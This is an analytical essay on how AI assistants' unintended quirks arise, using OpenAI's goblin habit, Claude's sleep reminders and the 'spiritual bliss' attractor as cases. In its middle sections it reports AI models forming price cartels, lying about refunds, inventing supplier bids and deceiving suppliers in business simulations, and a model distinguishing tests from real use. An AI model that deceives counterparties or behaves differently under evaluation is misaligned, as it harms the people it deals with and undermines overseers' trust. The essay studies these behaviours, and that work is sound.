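# Predicting AI assistants' quirks before release and explaining them afterward

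## What is an assistant quirk, and what counts as predicting one?

In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, reported that it kept telling them to go to sleep. One user said it often did this at about 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, called the habit a "character tic" and wrote that the company hoped to fix it in future models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*).

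Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their developers write down much of the behaviour they want and train the models further to answer requests. A quirk is a recurring behaviour, harmless or harmful, that the developer neither specified nor intended. The sleep messages are a quirk. Hundreds of people on Reddit had described them over several months, and the developer hopes to fix them, which suggests it did not intend them.

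It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer intended a behaviour. Some Claude users guessed that Anthropic had added the reminders to protect their wellbeing, or to save computing power by cutting sessions short. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought both guesses unlikely, but if either had been right, the behaviour would have been a feature. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a less settled case. Users can count the swear words in the answers, but they can't tell from the count alone whether ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, wanted a looser tone.

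A disposition is a stable tendency to behave a certain way across many prompts (the text users give the model), and a quirk is an unplanned disposition. Researchers can check for stability by rewording prompts. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, collected prompts to which several assistants had responded with misplaced behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request. They reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every rewording. Failure rates mostly stayed in the tens of per cent, only slightly below those for the original wording, so the failures are hard to attribute to one particular phrase.

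An origin account is a claim about which part of training produces a disposition, and how. Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineering professor, gave one with little detail when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may merely have been repeating a phrase that appeared in similar situations in its training data. Many explanations for quirks are not origin accounts. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested that the cause might be hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, or a tendency to wrap up when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once. Both suggestions place the immediate cause in the conditions of use.

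### The stages of training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines its output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next part of documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions. This produces a base model, which extends text and only incidentally answers questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, wrote two sentences about Bush and his dates in office, then stopped.

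Developers call everything after this stage post-training, and it uses three families of methods. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on pairs of prompts and example answers. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, the model is still trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but now on the sort of answers its developer wants. Fine-tuning in general means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

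In preference optimisation, a person or another model sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes answers like that one more likely. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then tune the assistant to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. Lambert points to a difference from supervised fine-tuning that bears on quirks: supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token, while human-feedback training rates whole responses and also pushes the model away from bad ones. The reward at best approximates what people want, so a model can become very good at earning it in ways nobody intended.

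The human-feedback method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule gives each answer a pass or a fail, for example by checking whether the final answer to a math problem is right.

Actual recipes have more steps. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes seven training stages for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models. The first four, which it shares with other versions, are pretraining, mid-training (more training on a narrower selection of data), an extension to longer texts, and supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. It then goes through another round of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with verifiable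 rewards. The developers used computer-generated data in several of these stages. A disposition could enter at any stage, and Murray and colleagues found preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken or amplify what a model picked up in supervised fine-tuning.

A model's activations also matter for prediction. When a model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list at each layer until it produces the next word. These intermediate numbers are the activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every prompt, so they record what the model is computing at that moment. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions in this space of numbers, called persona vectors. When the activations lie further along the direction for sycophancy, the answer tends to flatter more,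 and adding a push along that direction while the model runs increases the flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports extracting these vectors from copies of a model saved early in pretraining and using them to steer the fully trained version.

### Three moments at which a claim can come

An advance prediction is a dated statement of what behaviour will appear, made before the training run or test that could show it. The date matters because papers come out after their experiments. Researchers who say they expected a result may well be right, but readers can check this only if the researchers recorded the expectation first. Researchers can make a claim about a behaviour at three points, and a correct claim is evidence of something different at each.

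Before training, a forecaster has only the data and the recipe to go on. Tülu 3 shows what such a forecast could look like. Its training data contain the word "elucidate" about 2,000 times, with 85% of the occurrences in a single coding dataset, and the finished model sometimes answers formally worded requests with code that nobody asked for. Someone who had read the data and believed that models learn accidental associations could have predicted this behaviour. Murray and colleagues instead found the stray code first and traced it to the data afterwards, so their claim is an explanation. The same claim made before training would have tested the belief about accidental associations, because the forecast would have had no other support. Only a claim made from the data and recipe therefore tests an account of a quirk's origin directly.

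Few people have the information to make such a prediction. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents its training recipe stage by stage, and the developers of Tülu 3 released their full training data, but the companies behind the most widely used assistants keep most of theirs private. Forecasters of those models' quirks would generally have to be employees. When a forecaster writes the prediction also matters less than what they have seen. A researcher who works from the data alone, and writes after the run has finished but before anyone has questioned the model, knows no more about the outcome than one who wrote a month earlier.

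After training but before release, the developer can test the finished model. Murray and colleagues built a tool, SURF, that takes a written description of a failure and automatically searches for prompts that provoke it. The results may let the developer predict very well what users will run into, which is valuable in practice. But the test measures a disposition that already exists. A correct prediction is therefore due to the test, and a developer with no view about where the disposition came from could have made it too.

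A post hoc explanation is an account of a behaviour's cause constructed after the behaviour was observed, as when users have already seen it in a released model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), on the creature metaphors that spread through its GPT-5 models, is a well-known example. A post hoc explanation can be correct, and researchers can still test it by using it to predict what a further training run will produce.

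### How specific a prediction can be

Forecasts also differ in how much they commit to. *Story Imprinting* (2026) contains suitable material for examples. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of the stories a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. In a separate experiment, with a model named Kimi-K2.6, the characters' body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, although they never voiced it and went on giving good spreadsheet advice. Someone who had seen only the stories might have offered any of the following forecasts:

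- That something will change: "These stories will alter how the assistant behaves in ordinary chats."
- The direction of a named trait: "The assistant's preference for spreadsheet tasks will go down."
- A named behaviour: "The assistant will give harmful advice to users who insult it."
- A rate: "It will do so in 16% of conversations in which the user turns rude."

All four match what the researchers later found, but they would not deserve equal credit. It is hard to imagine a result that would have refuted the first. The forecast about spreadsheets would have been wrong only if the preference had risen or stayed the same. Many possible results would have contradicted the 16% figure, but the researchers measured it after training, and there is no record of anyone forecasting it.

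A rate also means little unless the forecaster names the prompts and a model for comparison. The model that gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users gave none to users who stayed polite. GPT-4.1 without the extra training gave harmful advice in 0.3% of the rude conversations, and a version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9%, so the 100 stories account for nearly all of the 16%. It is doubtful how well anyone could currently forecast such figures for a complete training recipe. Murray and colleagues judge that the direction of an effect from supervised fine-tuning seems to survive reinforcement learning, but that predicting its size afterwards "requires further study".

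A forecast is also more informative when few other causes could produce the behaviour it predicts. *Story Imprinting* reports other experiments using stories about characters who start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something. The researchers deliberately chose a nonsensical behaviour. If the assistant then talks about bees, the stories must be the source, whereas a more common habit might be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. A side effect is a change in behaviour outside the domain that the training data was meant to teach. A prediction that an assistant will become more flattering could come true for many reasons, so it lends each of them only a little support. The researchers planted the bee talk and wanted to see it, so it is a quirk only in a loose sense. Experiments like this show that training data can produce a disposition in this way, but not whether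 ordinary training runs do.

### Four accounts of where quirks come from

Most explanations of particular quirks draw on one of four general origin accounts.

During preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, the scorer gave higher marks to answers that happened to contain the behaviour, as OpenAI concluded about the goblins, and training made such answers more common.

A quirk can come from an accidental pattern in the post-training data. Developers assemble this data from many separate datasets, and the model learns coincidental links between the form of a prompt and the type of answer. Murray and colleagues use this to explain why Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this is incorrect and the correct answer is 13.

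*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the view that a base model learns in pretraining to imitate a vast range of people and fictional figures, and that post-training selects one of these characters and refines it. On this view, the character brings along traits that nobody trained for.

During post-training, the model learns that its character is an AI, and it falls back on how AIs behave in the stories and articles in its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues use this to explain a test in which researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about a secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of runaway machines in writing about AI.

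The account based on characters has a more exact form, which appears in the forum copy of the same post, *The persona selection model*. Pretraining leaves the model with a spread of hypotheses about who the assistant is, each with some weight. Every training example, a prompt *x* with an answer *y*, then acts as evidence. In the notation of probability, for a candidate character *c*:

new weight of *c* ∝ old weight of *c* × probability that *c* would answer *x* with *y*

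Training a model on an answer makes it more likely to play characters who would plausibly have given that answer, and less likely to play others. If a developer trains a model to slip security holes into code, for instance, malicious and sarcastic characters become more likely at the expense of competent and honest ones. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behavior this explains.

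Several of these accounts could be true of the same quirk. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, concludes that pretraining can instil values in a character but that post-training still has to turn them into behaviour. However, each account suggests a different check before a training run begins. A forecaster who suspects rewards would score sample answers and look for words or manners that are rewarded too highly. One who suspects accidental patterns would search the post-training datasets for features of prompts that tend to occur with one kind of answer. Under the character account, the forecaster would judge what sort of person would write these answers and what else that person would do. If the suspected source is text about AI, the forecaster would search the pretraining data, which can be done well before anyone writes examples of how the assistant should reply.

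## How do developers explain quirks after release?

OpenAI learned about its GPT-5 models' frequent mentions of goblins from people who used the models. No test score or training statistic had pointed to a problem. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time. Staff did the analysis that led to a cause only after GPT-5.4, when they and users noticed a bigger increase.

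### From a word count to a cause

That later analysis showed that goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", a personality setting in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued from these figures that the model hadn't merely picked up a trend from the internet, because then the word should have spread more evenly.

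This was a real test, since the figures could have come out even. But an internet fashion is a fairly weak rival explanation, and at least two others would also account for the concentration of goblins in the Nerdy personality. First, that personality's system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation, told the model to be playful with language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. A model might respond to that by mentioning goblins even if nobody had trained it on the Nerdy personality. Second, people who choose a nerdy assistant may be more likely to bring up fantasy creatures themselves.

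OpenAI's measurements during training rule out more explanations than any other step in its investigation. Staff tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins as training went on, and the rate rose both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Neither a fixed prompt nor the tastes of ChatGPT's users can explain a rate that climbs during training, so something in the training itself must have caused the increase.

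To find the cause, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers that the model had generated during reinforcement learning. Codex compared how various reward signals had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task with neither word. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

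If the signal had no bias for or against creatures, it would have scored them higher in about half of the datasets, so this result could also have counted against the explanation. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. An unbiased signal would reach 16 or more about 1.3% of the time, and a share this high would be even less likely with more datasets. But Codex picked this signal out of several because it looked unusual. With ten unbiased signals and 21 datasets, the chance that at least one would reach 16 is about one in eight. OpenAI reports neither the number of signals nor the size of the difference in scores, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence is.

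The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Staff could have checked this by swapping the word in otherwise identical answers. Whether the signal favoured the word or the playfulness hardly matters for explaining the goblins, because training makes high-scoring answers more common along with everything in them. It matters a good deal for predicting the next quirk, because a reward for playfulness, unlike a reward for goblins specifically, could have promoted almost any whimsical word.

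### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not explain from the reward audit why goblins also appeared without the prompt. In the training samples, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the prompted setting to the unprompted one.

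Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would any cause that affected all of the model's answers, such as a second reward signal or a batch of fine-tuning data. Equal proportional increases can also differ greatly in absolute size. If a word triples in both settings, it may become conspicuous in one and remain rare in the other. To separate transfer from a common cause, OpenAI would have had to train a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still increased. OpenAI does not describe such a run, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

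OpenAI then proposed a feedback loop to explain how a habit could grow from one stage of training to the next. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a tic, so the model produces the tic more often in its practice answers. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic.

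The evidence is consistent with the loop but does not test it. OpenAI staff searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The data therefore contained the kind of examples the loop requires. But OpenAI does not say how many there were, compare them with the data for earlier models, or report whether training on them strengthened the habit. A tic with a different origin would also have appeared in data made from the model's own answers.

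### GPT-5.5 and the unchecked prediction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop provides little evidence about what caused the habit, because two thirds of the mentions came from that personality, and retiring it would have removed most of them whatever the cause.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy responses left out of the comparison. If the Nerdy prompt alone had caused the quirk, GPT-5.5 should have used very few of these words. OpenAI explains the increase by saying that GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the root cause, which implies that the reward and the affected data were still part of its training.

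This explanation is plausible, and the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data support it. But OpenAI published it after employees had seen the goblins in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex. A prediction before those tests that the new model would mention goblins more often, despite lacking the personality, could easily have been wrong. The published account contains no such prediction, so the increase is consistent with the explanation but doesn't count as a successful prediction.

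For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures and published a command that lets users remove it. To address the suspected cause in later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words. If the explanation is right, models trained after that should have lost the habit. OpenAI does not seem to have published goblin rates for any of them, so this prediction has not been tested publicly.

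Filtering creature words out of the training data should make them rarer no matter what started the habit, so a low rate would not show that the reward caused it. Removing the reward without filtering the data would be a better test, as would counting another whimsical habit that the Nerdy reward encouraged and the filter missed. An outsider measuring the rate would also have to check that no instruction like the one in Codex was suppressing the words.

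### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

A developer can also publish its conclusion but hardly any of the work behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a long report on pre-release tests, contains a passage of a few sentences about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had trained that model in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents, meaning other AI programs that try to exploit it. The company "discovered" that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out of Opus 4.8.

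Anthropic claims that business training had the side effect of changing how honest the model was. It adds that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment, but the passage gives no experiment or figures. Readers can't tell whether staff trained versions of the model with and without the business material, which would be strong evidence, or noticed dishonest deals in the training transcripts and inferred that the training was the cause.

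Anthropic's account of the quirk's origin is also incomplete, because it identifies a part of training but doesn't explain how that training made the model dishonest. Perhaps the exercises rewarded profit, and lying to a supplier was profitable. Or perhaps, as in the character account, the model learned from hard bargaining to play a less scrupulous character in general. If the model learned dishonesty as a trading tactic, it should lie mainly in negotiations, whereas a change of character should also affect how truthfully it reports on its own programming work.

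Most of the public evidence on the change in behaviour comes from Andon Labs, a research company that runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. An AI model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and deal with customers. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing businesses and can write to one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these practices, the company found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it than in Opus 4.7.

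Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 got, and it often left its machine mostly empty. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to the same removal, which it says left the model more susceptible to scammers and less able to negotiate. A model with no training in resisting scams would be expected to fall for more of them, so the removal probably did affect how Opus 4.8 trades. But this is not evidence that the training had made Opus 4.7 dishonest.

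### What else differed between the two models

Any of the many changes in Opus 4.8 could have contributed to its better conduct. In its launch announcement, Anthropic lists honesty among the model's most prominent improvements and says the model is around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Removing the business training might explain some of this if that training had changed the model's whole character. But Anthropic trains all its models to be honest, and better honesty training could have improved both the coding reports and the model's conduct in the vending business. Anthropic does not say in the announcement how much each cause contributed.

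The models also differed in how much they reasoned, which affects the business results in particular. Andon Labs found that on the highest effort setting, "Max", Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore filled its working memory more often and had to compress its notes more than twice as often. When Andon Labs lowered the effort to "High", Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Some of the weakness that Anthropic attributed to the missing training may have come from information lost when the model compressed its notes.

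Opus 4.8 may also have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that an early version could distinguish real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. However, when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, its behaviour changed only modestly.

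Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 often considered the risk of punishment when reasoning in the simulation. In one run the model refused to raise prices jointly with a competitor because that was "risky and probably against the rules", and in another it considered whether anyone would report it, then went ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often given ethical reasons for refusing. Andon Labs took the difference as a sign that the motive had changed, in which case Opus 4.8 may have become more cautious without becoming more honest. However, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts.

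### The models before and after

The record of other Claude models makes Anthropic's explanation harder to judge. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes similar conduct in Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 came after Opus 4.8. Andon Labs tested Fable 5 in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) covers Opus 5.

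| Claude model | Conduct in the simulations | Business results |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Avoided refunds, coordinated prices | Ahead of all rivals at the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Price cartels, lies about refunds | Still the best on Vending-Bench 2 in June 2026 |
| Opus 4.8 | Price-fixing only, and less of it | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 | Price cartels, a lie to a supplier | Below Opus 4.7, and behind Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
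| Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids | Record average balance of $11,182 in competitive runs |

In the passage, Anthropic mentions the business training only for Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.6 had received similar training, its conduct fits the explanation. If it hadn't, something else can produce the same dishonesty, and the business training was at most one of several causes. Anthropic's phrase "contributed to" is compatible with either possibility.

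In further simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. But Fable 5 was also the only model to initiate collusion in five Arena runs, and it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Fable 5 may have formed more cartels partly because it sent roughly six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Even allowing for that, its rate of messages about coordinating prices was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

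When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. If Fable 5 received such training, the return of the cartels would support the original explanation and suggest that the new training had the same side effect as the old. If it did not, their return would count against business training as the main cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, does not mention business skills in its general description of the training. It does report that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment in Anthropic's own tests, so the decline that Andon Labs saw may be confined to business settings.

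Profit and dishonesty don't always go together, so training that increases one may not increase the other. They did go together in Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 had both poor results and cleaner conduct. But Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 and still finished behind it in the Arena.

### What the fixes could test

OpenAI and Anthropic each looked for a cause after the behaviour came to light, then changed the training. OpenAI had done much the same in 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o and then published its explanation. A cause is much easier to find once the behaviour is known. The audit of the reward signals compared answers with and without two words, which staff knew to look for because a colleague had run into them. They could have made the same comparison before GPT-5.1 came out, but they would have had no reason to pick "goblin" from the thousands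 of words that a reward might favour.

The changes to training test each explanation. If Opus 4.8 had lied about refunds as often as Opus 4.7, Anthropic would have had to look for another cause. OpenAI would have to do the same if its later models kept talking about goblins. These tests are only partial because other things changed at the same time. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model that differ only in the suspected material, as some researchers have done. A company trying to fix a product has less reason to pay for that, because the surest way to get rid of the habit is to remove every plausible cause at once, even though nobody will then know which one was responsible.

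## Why can a plausible story be told about almost any quirk?

Nobody has established why two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, end up in something like a shared meditation. Anthropic's system card for the model, published in May 2025, called this behavior a "spiritual bliss" attractor (an attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points). Staff had connected two copies and given them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, stretches of blank space or strings of emoji (one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji).

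Claude reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the tests gave it specific tasks, some of them harmful. When staff let the two copies end their conversation at any time, the copies stopped after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual came up. Anthropic wrote that the state emerged without intentional training, so it counts as a quirk. Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, two Anthropic researchers who had run such experiments, discussed it in an interview, *Claude Finds God*. Fish said the causes were still very uncertain, and that they had rather hoped somebody else would have worked them out by then.

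### Explaining bliss and its opposite

All four general accounts of where quirks come from can explain the bliss. They can just as easily explain the opposite, in which two copies with complete freedom stay level-headed, discuss practical matters and never turn to spiritual topics.

| Origin account | Why the copies turn blissful | Why the copies stay sober |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Scorers preferred warm answers, so each copy meets warmth with more warmth. | Scorers preferred answers that keep to the point, so neither copy wanders into mysticism. |
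| Accidental patterns in post-training data | Open-ended prompts mostly came with reflective answers, and this prompt is very open-ended. | Prompts without a request mostly came with brief, polite answers, and this prompt contains no request. |
| A character from pretraining | Post-training selected a thoughtful, open-hearted person, and such people seek spiritual connection. | Post-training selected a thoughtful, careful person, and such people distrust grand spiritual claims. |
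| Text about AI | In stories, AIs that talk among themselves awaken and outgrow human concerns. | In stories, AIs that talk among themselves exchange information coldly and efficiently. |

None of the eight explanations is absurd. Someone would probably find the middle column reasonable after seeing only the blissful transcripts, or the last column after seeing only sober ones.

The reward account can be adjusted by changing which quality scorers are said to have preferred. A good answer is often warm, curious and to the point all at once, so a scorer that favours good answers favours all three qualities. Someone who has seen the bliss can therefore explain it by a preference for warmth, but could have cited a preference for getting to the point if they had seen sobriety instead.

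The account based on accidental patterns doesn't specify which feature of the prompt matters. The prompt "You have complete freedom" is open-ended, contains no request, addresses the reader directly and is four words long. Post-training data could link any of these features to some type of answer, so someone explaining a quirk afterward can choose the link that leads to the observed behaviour.

"Thoughtful" appears in both columns of the character account because it can describe a mystic or a sceptic. The formula for weighing characters is similarly flexible, because nobody has measured how likely an open-hearted seeker or a careful sceptic would be to give the training answers. Anyone who applies the formula to Claude has to estimate those probabilities by imagining each character, and already knowing how Claude behaves can influence the estimates.

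An explanation based on text about AI depends on which stories the explainer has in mind. Bowman pointed out that science fiction alone contains plenty of AIs that do frightening things. Other people had published conversations in which copies of Claude mixed end-of-the-world prophecy with the look of a computer terminal, and Bowman had written prompts meant to produce more of them. He got almost none, while bliss turned up everywhere. If the prophecies had appeared, stories about frightening AIs would have explained them at least as well as stories about awakening AIs explain the bliss.

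Researchers sometimes have to explain real results that point in opposite directions. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen gave eight assistants a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the assistants rated the world below the human mean on all four scales. The base model Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three of the scales, but its post-trained version scored below that range on the same three. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may come to represent the world as less safe and less good. Bowman, by contrast, attributes the bliss to fine-tuning that made Claude warm and open-hearted.

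Both suggestions may be right, because a developer can train for caution and warmth at the same time. But anyone who accepts both can use post-training to explain either gloom or joy. Lopez-Sola and colleagues present their suggestion as only one possibility, and propose testing it by separating the training data on harmlessness from the data on helpfulness.

None of the four accounts explains on its own why a mild tendency becomes so extreme. Bowman favours adding a feedback loop, an idea the interviewers credited to the writer Scott Alexander. In this account, fine-tuning leaves Claude with a slight tendency to take conversations in a warm, curious direction. When two copies talk, each responds to the other's warmth with a little more, and after 50 rounds they are producing mantras and spiral emoji. But Claude has many slight tendencies, and a feedback loop could amplify any of them. Fish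 said he wasn't too surprised that two copies would go to some extreme, but he would not have guessed this one.

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, raised a good objection. A process that feeds on itself should become increasingly frantic, yet long conversations calm down, and after many empty turns a copy may send a single candle emoji. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation would go wrong at several points. A defender could reply that the copies start amplifying calm once a calm message appears, but the original idea doesn't imply that this should happen, or when.

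The loop would also explain quite different endings. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (2025), most conversations between paired models ended with the two repeating each other's last message. Other explanations of the bliss are easy to find. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) links it to self-reference, in which a model keeps attending to its own processing. A forum comment, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, gives three explanations that its writer found plausible.

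### Why the explanations are so flexible

A large model's pretraining text is so varied that it contains something resembling almost any behaviour. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) examines chats in which one of its researchers steered Claude towards spiritual themes, and considers the cultural roots of the language Claude used. Anyone who looks for such roots in the pretraining text can expect to find them. But the same text also contains a great deal of dry technical discussion, which could have served as the source if Claude had sounded sober instead. A match between a quirk and the pretraining text is informative only if text of that kind is unusually common, or if models trained on less of it behave differently.

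Secrecy gives explainers even more freedom. To get from a general account to a particular quirk, they need auxiliary assumptions, such as that Anthropic's scorers preferred warm answers. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Opus 4 only as a "proprietary mix" of public internet information and non-public data, so outsiders can't check most of these assumptions and can freely swap one for another. Employees know more, but even they can't easily compare released models. Bowman said that Claude models differ in their pretraining, their data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it, so comparing them reveals little about where the bliss came from.

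People also explain only the quirks they notice. If post-training had selected an open-hearted character, one might also expect Claude to reminisce about old friends or write love poetry unprompted. Nobody publishes an analysis of a habit Claude doesn't have, so people never treat these missing habits as evidence against the explanation. What people notice depends partly on their surroundings. Bowman suspected that the bliss was attracting more attention because meditation is a popular subject in the San Francisco Bay Area.

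Another reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. In the interview, Bowman said that the feedback loop "feels about right" as an explanation, but he and Fish had been surprised to see the bliss appear with so little prompting. Their surprise is better evidence of how predictable the bliss was than Bowman's later sense that the explanation fits.

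Hindsight bias can lead an honest researcher into HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), which means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as though it came first. Others do it deliberately. *State of the field*, a survey of why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted her data, and quotes the view that this is "akin to fabricating experimental results". A researcher who misremembers what they expected misleads readers just as much.

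### Two calculations

An investigator who checks enough possible causes will probably find one that fits by chance. Someone investigating the bliss could list 40 candidates among the datasets, reward signals, fictional characters and types of story that might have influenced Claude. The list might even include the staff's meditation retreats. Collier remarked that the behaviour started after half of Anthropic's employees had begun going on them, but Bowman thought the timing was mostly a coincidence.

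Suppose that none of the 40 candidates has anything to do with the quirk, and that each has an independent 5% chance of resembling it closely enough to look like a cause. Then:

chance of no match = 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

chance of at least one match ≈ 87%

On average, two irrelevant candidates would match. If the real cause were also on the list and matched, the investigator would typically have to choose among three convincing candidates. To keep the risk of any false match across the whole list to 5%, the investigator would need a standard that each irrelevant candidate has only about a 0.13% chance of meeting.

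The 5% is only an illustration, and real candidates are rarely independent. A reward for warmth and a dataset of warm conversations would tend to match or fail together, which lowers the 87%. But the problem is familiar in statistics. Cohen and Jensen show in *Overfitting Explained* that chance results look significant if an analyst picks the best of several candidates and then tests it as if it had been the only one. The same problem affects OpenAI's search through its reward signals for the source of the goblins.

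The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared many aspects of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found a number of high correlations, but it made so many comparisons that some would probably have appeared by chance. A researcher who picked one correlation afterwards and presented it as the original hypothesis would hide how many comparisons were made, which readers need to know to judge the result.

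The second calculation compares a vague account with a more definite one. Suppose there are 50 possible quirks and exactly one will appear. The vague account fits them all equally well, so it gives each a probability of 2%. The definite account gives bliss 40% and divides the remaining 60% among the other 49. If bliss then appears:

40% ÷ 2% = 20

The evidence favours the definite account 20 to 1. Someone who had thought the two accounts equally likely should now be about 95% confident in the definite one, and someone who had thought the definite one only a tenth as likely as the vague one should now think it twice as likely. Any other quirk would have favoured the vague account by about 1.6 to 1, because the definite account gave each of the others a probability of only 1.2%.

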